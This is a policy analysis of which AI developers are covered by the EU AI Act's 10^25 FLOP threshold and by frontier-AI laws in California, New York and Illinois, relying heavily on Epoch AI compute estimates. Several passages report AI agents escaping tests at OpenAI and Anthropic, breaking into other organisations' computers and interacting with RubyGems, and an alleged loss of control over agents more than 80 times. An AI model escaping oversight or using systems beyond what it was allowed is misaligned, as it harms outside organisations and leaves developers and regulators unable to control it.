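Signing the Code is optional, but the AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to any company, including Meta, that offers a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP in the EU. As of early November 2026, the Commission had apparently not published the list of models that the Act requires, so nobody outside the Commission can see every company covered. Public evidence suggests that the threshold covers between five and thirteen companies, and most of the likely ones are well known.

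### How a model crosses the line

Article 51 of the Act classifies a model as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Seoul commitments define frontier AI in almost the same words, but the Act adds a compute threshold. If a developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Officials can therefore apply the rules without first testing the model against others.

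The threshold covers only general-purpose models. These must pass a lower compute threshold and be able to generate language, according to a Commission statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. A company could use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that only forecasts the weather and have no duties under this part of the Act.

Article 52 contains the rest of the procedure. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, does not seem to have changed it. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July labels the passages that the package added or changed, and none of them are in Article 52.

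A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. Large training runs take months and developers reserve the chips in advance, so most will know before training starts. If a company decides on 1 March to do a run of 3 x 10^25 FLOP that will end in August, it must notify the Commission by about 15 March, five months before the model is finished. The Commission's private records may therefore include models that outside researchers have never heard of.

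With its notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company might make this argument for a model that used a lot of compute on a failed experiment and performs far worse than others of its size. If the Commission rejects the arguments as too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. Article 52 doesn't require anyone to publish the arguments or the decision, so an outsider who estimates that a model used 2 x 10^25 FLOP can't be certain that the rules on systemic risk apply to it.

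The Commission can also add models on its own authority. It may designate a model with systemic risk that the provider failed to report, and it may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above. According to the Act's recitals, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*, the criteria include:

- the quality or size of the training data
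- the number of business and individual users
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its autonomy, and the tools it can use

Under an annex to the Act, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A small model trained cheaply on a larger model's output could meet this threshold.

The Commission can start this process itself or act on an alert from its Scientific Panel. The panel's 60 independent experts also advise on how to classify models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. An alert needs the support of a simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

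A count of models above 10^25 FLOP could include some that the Commission has exempted and miss smaller ones that it has designated. No exemption or designation has been publicly confirmed, so the errors are probably small for now.

### Whose model it is

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, even for free. A bank that builds a chatbot on one of OpenAI's models doesn't become the provider of that model.

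It's harder to say who the provider is when one company changes another's model. Many businesses download an open model such as Llama and train it further on their own data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines offer indicative criteria for when this creates a new model, but no exhaustive method, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. The main criterion is compute. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the result if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be:

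(3.8 x 10^25) / 3 ≈ 1.3 x 10^25 FLOP

The modification alone would exceed the systemic-risk threshold and cost about $9 million at the rental price used in Heim and Koessler's estimates. If the original model poses systemic risk, a company that neither knows nor can estimate how much compute went into it uses a third of the threshold instead. That is about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP, or $2.3 million.

Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less than a third of the original compute, so the rule excludes thousands of businesses that adapt open models. A little-known company could still cross the threshold by spending heavily on reinforcement learning for an open model.

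### Reaching the EU market

The Act covers models that a provider places on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A developer in California or Hangzhou has the same duties as one in Paris if Europeans can use its model through an app, a download or a paid API. If the developer in Hangzhou sold an equally large model only in China, it would have no duties under the Act. The EU list is therefore shorter than a worldwide list of developers above 10^25 FLOP, even if every estimate of training compute is right.

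The threshold also omits companies that train and use models only for their own AI research. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by a contributor to the Code, explains that the Act doesn't regulate such models. The commentary calls this a crucial gap because people could lose control of an AI system inside the company that built it.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' computers. This made it a practical question whether the EU's AI Act covers models still in testing. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers' duties last from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Some lawyers disagree and argue that the Act's research exemption covers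 testing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation and a model in testing isn't yet a product on the market.

In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market. This could be consistent with the Commission's statement to Soares if the duties apply retroactively to pre-training once a company brings a model to market.

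The dispute matters a lot for enforcement but much less for counting companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell large models in the EU, so they count whichever side is right. The count would change only if a company had trained a very large model without ever releasing one.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to EUbusiness. Llama 3.1 405B is old enough to qualify, and a developer whose large models all predate 2 August 2025 may not have had to do anything yet.

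### The unpublished list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish the list but sets no deadline. The Commission's web page for the article links to the guidelines but not to a list.

The Commission must already have much of the information. Its AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025 and discussed compliance with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. But the Commission has been reluctant to share even basic facts about the market. In September 2026 it wouldn't say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

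According to a law firm's website, a Commission decision in May 2026 named three models. The claim is unconfirmed, and the Commission's page on Article 52 doesn't link to any such decision. A complete list would include more than three models, since CSET names models above the threshold from four companies. The decision could have designated three particular models, but it would be unwise to rely on it without a document from the Commission.

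Without the list, anyone who wants to use the threshold to identify developers has to estimate the training compute of each large model, check whether Europeans can use it, and assume that the Commission hasn't exempted or designated any models.

Publication would help a great deal, but a researcher would still have to group the models by company, and the Commission would depend on providers to come forward. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software-sharing service. Reporting an incident is different from notifying the Commission of a new model, but both depend on the company. A company whose own estimate was just below 10^25 FLOP might never notify the Commission.

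### The information requests of August 2026

The best evidence about who is on the Commission's private list comes from the formal requests for information it began sending in August 2026. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but the press reported them on 26 August.

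The Commission sent two sets of questions. One went to developers of advanced models and covered how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gives that figure only for the copyright requests. A small company with a model well below 10^25 FLOP could receive a copyright request, so the figure can't be taken as a count of frontier developers.

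Virkkunen didn't say how many companies received the security questions. She told Euractiv that the Commission sent the questions to some developers of the "most advanced" models and left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. A list of recipients would therefore omit some of the companies that the threshold covers, possibly the most cooperative ones.

On 9 October Virkkunen said in an interview that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She added that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, but the report doesn't name them or specify whether the requests concerned security or copyright. This doesn't prove that the EU considers any Chinese developer to be above the threshold.

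Some reports, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October, described the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the escaped agents as an investigation. The Commission seems not to have opened one in the legal sense. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that requests for information are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. In November Virkkunen was still describing an investigation as something the Commission could open.

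ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports the latest known step. On 6 November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. It was still analysing the companies' answers to the August requests. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that the companies didn't always know what their own agents were doing.

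ZDFheute's *Was die EU gegen Risiken tun kann* reported that officials in Brussels weren't discussing a ban on any model, that it was unclear how likely fines were, and that such cases usually take months or years. A fine would identify a provider, but a list of developers based on fines would stay very short for a long time.

### How many providers there are

An estimate of 5 to 15 companies circulates in discussions of the Act, but its origin is unclear, so it deserves little weight on its own. The Commission refers to providers of "the most advanced models" without giving a number. One clue to the number is the statement on its enforcement powers page that "most of the relevant providers have signed" the Code.

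That sentence gives a rough upper limit on the total. By the classification used earlier for the Code, seven signatories develop very large models. If the threshold covers all seven and they make up more than half of the relevant providers, there are at most 13 providers. The four companies on CSET's list and Meta all have a large enough model, so there are at least five. A range of 5 to 13 is close to the circulating estimate, which makes that estimate more believable.

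The maximum is less certain than the minimum. It would rise to 17 if two more signatories had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP without telling the public. The Commission may also have used "most" loosely, or counted only the providers that had notified it.

By the same arithmetic, if the threshold covers seven signatories, it could cover at most six companies that hadn't signed the Code. Meta is probably one, leaving at most five others. But eight large Chinese developers, NVIDIA and Apple haven't signed either. Either the threshold doesn't cover several of these companies, perhaps because they don't offer a large enough model in the EU, or the Commission was thinking only of companies it had already dealt with.

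Journalists have used a shorter list. In July 2025, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as companies whose models the new rules would affect. Euractiv asked the same five for comment in August 2026. The reporters chose these companies themselves and left out xAI, which has a stronger claim to be on the list than Mistral.

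The table gives the likeliest names, with the evidence for each.

| Developer | Why the threshold probably covers it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CSET lists a model above the threshold; Virkkunen named the company | Very little |
| OpenAI | CSET lists a model above the threshold; Virkkunen named the company | Very little |
| Google | CSET lists a model above the threshold | Very little |
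| xAI | CSET lists Grok 3; xAI signed the Code's safety chapter | Very little |
| Meta | Its own figure for Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP | Duties for that model may not apply until August 2027 |
| Mistral AI | Signed the Code; press reports name it | Relies on outside estimates of compute |
| Amazon | Signed the Code; trains its own large models | Relies on outside estimates of compute |
| Microsoft | Signed the Code; trains its own large models | Relies on outside estimates of compute |

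All of the first five companies in the table have published a safety framework, as have seven of the eight overall (88%), all except Mistral. If the threshold also covered five Chinese developers without public frameworks, the share would fall to 7 of 13 (54%).

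## Which developers do California, New York and Illinois cover?

California's SB 53 probably covers fewer companies than the EU's AI Act, because its compute threshold is ten times as high and it adds a revenue test. California doesn't publish a list of covered companies, but public evidence suggests there are four to seven, excluding Chinese developers. New York's law has the same two tests and should produce an official list in 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law.

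### The two tests

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If a developer used 8 x 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model and then 3 x 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 x 10^26 would exceed the threshold.

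A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers below that threshold have much lighter duties.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
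| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, with a review at least once a year |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using its own models internally | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

Under California's definition, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute, even if it never finishes or releases the model. EU duties apply only if a model reaches the EU market, so California's rules could cover a company that trained a huge model only for its own research, while the EU's might not. California's definition is therefore more complete in principle, but outsiders can't observe what a company intends.

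Amendments to California's bill added a $100 million revenue test to the existing compute test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. By September, lawmakers had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, according to a later committee analysis. They also removed the state attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the Department of Technology now sends the legislature recommended changes each year.

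A company with a large enough model and $300 million in revenue would have had the full set of duties under the July version, but it has only the lighter ones under the final law.

### Two lists with one name in common

In mid-2025, when the revenue test was still $100 million, supporters of the bill said that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet both tests. Epoch AI's table of large models had two entries above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Of the three companies named, only xAI appeared in both sources.

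Revenue can't explain the difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed $100 million the year before. The sources must have differed on compute, and neither company had published a figure for its largest model. The bill's supporters went by what was publicly known, while Epoch AI estimates compute from indirect evidence when a developer doesn't disclose it. Such estimates are imprecise. If an estimate of 8 x 10^25 could be off by a factor of two, the true figure could be from 4 x 10^25 to 1.6 x 10^26, and the developer could be above or below the threshold.

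Timing may also have played a part. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so someone using slightly older data would have missed it. The bill also covered companies that had only begun training a large enough model, and a table of finished models wouldn't include those.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives a third answer, and it contradicts itself. It puts the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs, so that no current model meets it, but it also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The law would cover no one if nobody had trained or started training a model that large. The claim about current models is the mistaken one, since Meta used 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and the threshold is less than three times that. Brookings may have arrived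 at five to eight companies by treating revenue as a separate way to qualify.

### A reconstructed roster

The covered developers are easier to guess now than in 2025. At the growth rate Heim and Koessler reported, a developer a tenth of the way to the threshold in early 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, would have reached it by late 2026. Meta needed only 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which would have taken about eight months at that rate.

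The table applies both tests to the eight companies that the EU threshold most likely covers.

| Developer | Evidence on compute | Revenue over $500 million | Covered by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The bill's supporters already counted it in 2025 | Yes | Almost certainly |
| xAI | Epoch AI put Grok-3 above the threshold | Yes, with its affiliates | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Epoch AI's speculative estimate put Claude Opus 4 above the threshold | Yes | Almost certainly |
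| Google | Trains models that compete directly with those of the three above | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B was at 38% of the threshold in 2024 | Yes | Probably |
| Microsoft | Little public evidence, though Brookings lists it | Yes | Uncertain |
| Amazon | Little public evidence | Yes | Uncertain |
| Mistral AI | Little public evidence | Probably not in 2025 | Probably not |

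This gives a minimum of four companies and a maximum of seven, slightly below Brookings' range. Microsoft and Amazon are the hardest to place. Both easily pass the revenue test, but to be frontier developers they would have to train a model above 10^26 FLOP themselves, not just sell access to other companies' models. NVIDIA and Apple are in a similar position, though there is less reason to think that either has trained such a model.

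The definition doesn't depend on where a developer is based, so a wealthy foreign company with a large enough model could also qualify, although California might struggle to enforce the law against it.

### What companies and the state have published

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to post a safety framework on their websites, so publication since January 2026 is some evidence of who is covered. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies had fuller frameworks by July 2026, as legal deadlines approached. That is consistent with the first five names in the table, which are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

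However, a framework alone is weak evidence that a company is a large frontier developer. Cohere, Magic and Naver published frameworks after the Seoul commitments, and none of them is likely to be one. Microsoft and Amazon also had frameworks before SB 53 became law. A document written specifically for the California law, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, is much better evidence, though a company near the threshold might publish one to be safe.

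The law also produces a few other kinds of public evidence about which developers it covers. A large frontier developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of material it removed and why. If either explanation mentioned SB 53, that would suggest the company thinks the law applies to it. Transparency reports are less useful because a developer can include the required information in an ordinary model card, which companies outside the law also publish.

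All seven possible members of this roster have published a safety framework, so the researcher who wanted to know what share of frontier developers have one would get 100%, compared with 60% from the Seoul list and 32% from the EU Code. She should expect a high share because the law requires a framework. If she had also used the frameworks to decide which companies belonged on the roster, the share would have been 100% by definition.

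California's own reports won't help much in identifying the developers it covers. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but the information must be anonymised and aggregated. The same restriction applies to the attorney general's annual report on whistleblowers. Companies' incident reports and their summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. At best, the totals might give a rough idea of how many developers had reported something, and those could include frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

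The incident report may also be nearly empty, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it, and the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those episodes might not have been reportable.

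The lawsuit also doesn't settle whether OpenAI is a large frontier developer, because the state sued under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which apply to companies of any size.

### Borderline cases

Money from investors isn't revenue, so a well-funded start-up can be subject to only the lighter duties. Safe Superintelligence, which a former chief scientist of OpenAI co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars within a year without selling a product. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, and wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. A count of large frontier developers would exclude it, even if its model were among the best.

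The revenue test also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory inside a large corporation therefore passes the test from the start. xAI passes partly because of revenue from the social network X, with which it merged in March 2025. X's revenue would probably have counted even without the merger, because Elon Musk already controlled both companies. Investors without control aren't affiliates, so Amazon's and Google's minority stakes in Anthropic wouldn't by themselves add those companies' revenue to Anthropic's.

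The affiliate rule combines the revenue of affiliated companies but doesn't treat them as one company. The frontier developer is whoever trained the model, which could be a subsidiary, its parent, or arguably both.

On a literal reading of the law, a company that builds on an open model could create a frontier model that has no frontier developer. Suppose a company downloaded Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP to train, and used another 7 x 10^25 to train it further. The total would be about 1.1 x 10^26, so the result would be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither Meta nor the company would have used enough alone to qualify. In the EU, the company would clearly be the provider, since it used far more than a third of the original compute.

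The text also doesn't specify whether a company stops qualifying if it abandons a training run. A company that started a run of 1.5 x 10^26 FLOP in June would qualify then because of the compute it intended to use, but its status would be unclear if it cancelled the run in July after 2 x 10^25 FLOP. The revenue test is simpler because it starts afresh every January. A company with revenue of $520 million one year and $480 million the next would count as large for one year and then return to the lighter duties.

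### New York's register

New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A smaller model also counted as a frontier model if the developer had trained it on a frontier model or its output to similar capability and spent more than $5 million on compute. The final version uses California's two tests instead.

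The change excludes the same kind of start-up as California's revenue test. A company that had spent $150 million on compute and had no sales would have been a large developer under the original text, but isn't under the final one. Outsiders would have found the spending test harder to apply, though, because companies rarely publish what they spend on training, while revenue figures often reach investors and the press.

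On 10 November 2026 New York opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. Neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company that the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). News reports such as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Those are safe examples, but they don't help decide whether the law covers less clear-cut companies.

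New York's register should be the best official list of large frontier developers in the United States, since the state must publish the names of those that have filed. A company's disclosure statement must give its identity and contact details, and its owners if it is privately or closely held, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. If the state also published the ownership details, they would help researchers group subsidiaries with their parents. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes ownership or the information in the statement changes materially.

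The register could still include companies that don't qualify. A company that is unsure whether it qualifies might register to avoid a dispute, and one that stops qualifying might stay listed until its next renewal. The register could also leave out some frontier developers. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A chatbot available to New Yorkers would presumably count, wherever its developer is based, but a Californian company that used its largest model only in its own offices might not have to register. Some academic research is also exempt.

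Large frontier developers have some reason to register, because the law bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. Infobae reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, although a state spokesperson gave no details on how the state would act against companies that don't register. Registered developers also share the cost of running the disclosure system, so each has a small financial reason to want its competitors to register.

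Companies will have to work out privately whether they are covered. National Law Review advises developers to write a memorandum recording whether their models qualify, their assumptions about compute, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to New York. Together, these memoranda would answer most of the questions in this section, but companies have little reason to publish them. Some companies will probably conclude that they fall just below the threshold, and the register won't show how many.

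### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The Illinois Senate Democrats' press release about the bill's sponsor, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, describes the companies covered by the law as those developing models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

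Illinois probably covers the same companies as California, since a version of the Illinois bill on the General Assembly's website defines an affiliate in the same words as SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised. It says they are in effect a national standard because the developers will operate in all three states.

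The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later. The audits could give outsiders more evidence of which developers are covered, since a company that hires an auditor for SB 315 presumably believes that it qualifies. Until 2028, New York's register is likely to be more useful.

### The review of the definitions

The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The reason, according to the law firm Orrick in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), is that more models could cross the threshold as computing improves and investment continues, bringing more developers under the law.

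The first review doesn't seem to have appeared as of November 2026. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's index of agency reports, showed no filing in August. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until the end of May, through a form described in its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and may publish them with the submitters' names. A company that objected to a definition because it would be covered would be identifying itself.

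The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, how complicated the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. These aims conflict. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use, so they can plan around a compute threshold, but outsiders often can't check the figure. Outsiders with access to a model could check a test based on its measured capabilities, but the developer wouldn't know the result until after training. Counting the companies would be much easier if outsiders could verify which ones met the definition.

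The department can only make recommendations, and the legislature would have to adopt them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), still lists which companies the law should cover as one of the choices California has to make early.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom wants developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. California legislators can propose new bills from 7 December 2026. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish any compute figures. The panel's proposal still wouldn't reveal the total compute that decides whether the law covers a developer.

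## Whom do compute-based counts include?

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so identifying those above a threshold requires outside estimates. The most thorough public set is probably Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. Its 33 models come from 12 developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. Five of these are almost certainly above the threshold, and three are so close to it that a small error in the estimates would remove them from the list. A later estimate adds Alibaba as a thirteenth.

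The list is a useful comparison for the rosters because it doesn't depend on which companies signed a pledge or where they do business. But its newest models date from around May 2025, and Epoch AI was still showing the same table in late November 2026.

### How Epoch AI found the models

Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from seven companies that it knew had enough chips for very large training runs: ByteDance, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It looked more briefly at other companies already in its database.

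To find lesser-known developers, it looked for models that scored at least as well on common benchmarks as the lowest-scoring of three models known to be above the threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). It also searched two Chinese leaderboards for models that beat those just under the threshold, such as Llama 3 70B. It then estimated each candidate's training compute.

A search like this finds models that perform well more easily than models that are merely large. If a company used 2 x 10^25 FLOP to train a model that performed badly and published no details, Epoch AI would probably miss it. Epoch AI reviewed Microsoft thoroughly and put none of its models on the list. Amazon has no models on the list either, but it wasn't one of the seven companies that Epoch AI reviewed in full.

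Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had more computing power than Meta had used, so Epoch AI put those models above the threshold. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models above it.

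Some of the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out have estimates whose error range includes 10^25 FLOP. Others did well on leaderboards and came from wealthy developers that disclosed too little for an estimate. One of the 22 is Kling, a video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. If Kling were above the threshold, Kuaishou would join the list of developers.

### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

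According to *Estimation*, part of the documentation for Epoch AI's model database, Epoch AI first looks for a compute figure published by the developer, such as the one Inflection gave for Inflection-2. Otherwise, it prefers to multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, as in the earlier calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. ByteDance, Huawei, Meta and NVIDIA are on the list because of this calculation.

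If the parameters or tokens are unknown, Epoch AI can work from the hardware, as in the earlier H100 example. Its own example is an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 1.25 x 10^14 FLOP per second. Assuming 30% of peak speed:

2,500 days x 86,400 seconds x (1.25 x 10^14) x 0.3 ≈ 8.1 x 10^21 FLOP

Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of the chips' peak speed, so a compute estimate for the same chips could be two-thirds higher at the top of that range than at the bottom. The number of chips is often uncertain too. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

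Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists cost as another source of compute estimates. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by a cloud provider's rental price to get the computing time. Such estimates are sensitive to the assumed price and speed of the chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same relationship to convert FLOP into dollars, assuming that chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in pre-training. Across these ranges, the amount of training compute that the same budget could buy varies almost fivefold.

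As a last resort, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to models whose training compute it knows, because scores rise slowly with compute at first, then quickly, and level off near the maximum. It then finds the amount of compute at which the curve matches the model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

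To test this method, Epoch AI hid the figures for models whose training compute it knew and estimated them from the models' scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and 90% of the errors were between factors of 1.1 and 5.0. In two of the seven comparisons it published, the estimate wrongly put a model above the EU threshold, which would have added it to the list. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 x 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 x 10^25, and a Llama 3 model that used 6.3 x 10^24 was estimated at 2.0 x 10^25.

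GPT-4.5 shows how much the choice of method can matter. The list puts it at 6.4 x 10^25 FLOP based on its benchmark scores. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The low end of each range gives about 9 x 10^25 FLOP if the chips ran at 30% of peak speed, and the high end gives about 7 x 10^26 if they ran at 50%. Both methods put GPT-4.5 well above the EU threshold, but the benchmark estimate is below California's threshold and most of the hardware range is above it.

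The benchmark estimate is probably too low. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5, and a later Epoch AI table puts GPT-5 at 6.6 x 10^25.

### Which names are firm

Epoch AI labels each compute estimate by how far off it might be. In its current documentation, "confident" means that the true figure is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. The list of 33 uses the labels "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative", which probably correspond to these three levels in the same order.

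The table shows each developer's largest estimate, with a rough judgement of how secure its place is.

| Developer | Models on the list | Largest estimate (FLOP) | Label | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 x 10^26 | High-precision | Almost certain |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 x 10^26 | Speculative | Almost certain |
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 x 10^25 | Low-precision | Almost certain |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 x 10^25 | High-precision | Almost certain |
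| Google | 6 | 5.0 x 10^25 | Low-precision | Almost certain |
| Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 x 10^25 | Low-precision | Probable |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 x 10^25 | High-precision | Probable |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 x 10^25 | Low-precision | Probable |
| NVIDIA | 1 | 1.8 x 10^25 | High-precision | Probable |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 x 10^25 | Low-precision | Borderline |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 x 10^25 | High-precision | Borderline |
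| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 x 10^25 | High-precision | Borderline |

The labels alone are too strict a test because they depend heavily on how much a company disclosed. None of the nine high-precision estimates belongs to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Under that test, only Meta and xAI would be secure, since every other developer's error range extends below 10^25 FLOP.

The amount of hardware these companies have makes up for the weak estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100 chip equivalents. The median estimates are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, as Epoch AI now calls xAI. Even SpaceXAI could perform 10^25 operations in about half a day if it used all its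 chips for training at 40% of peak speed. With 1% of them, it would take about seven weeks. All five have therefore very likely trained a model that large.

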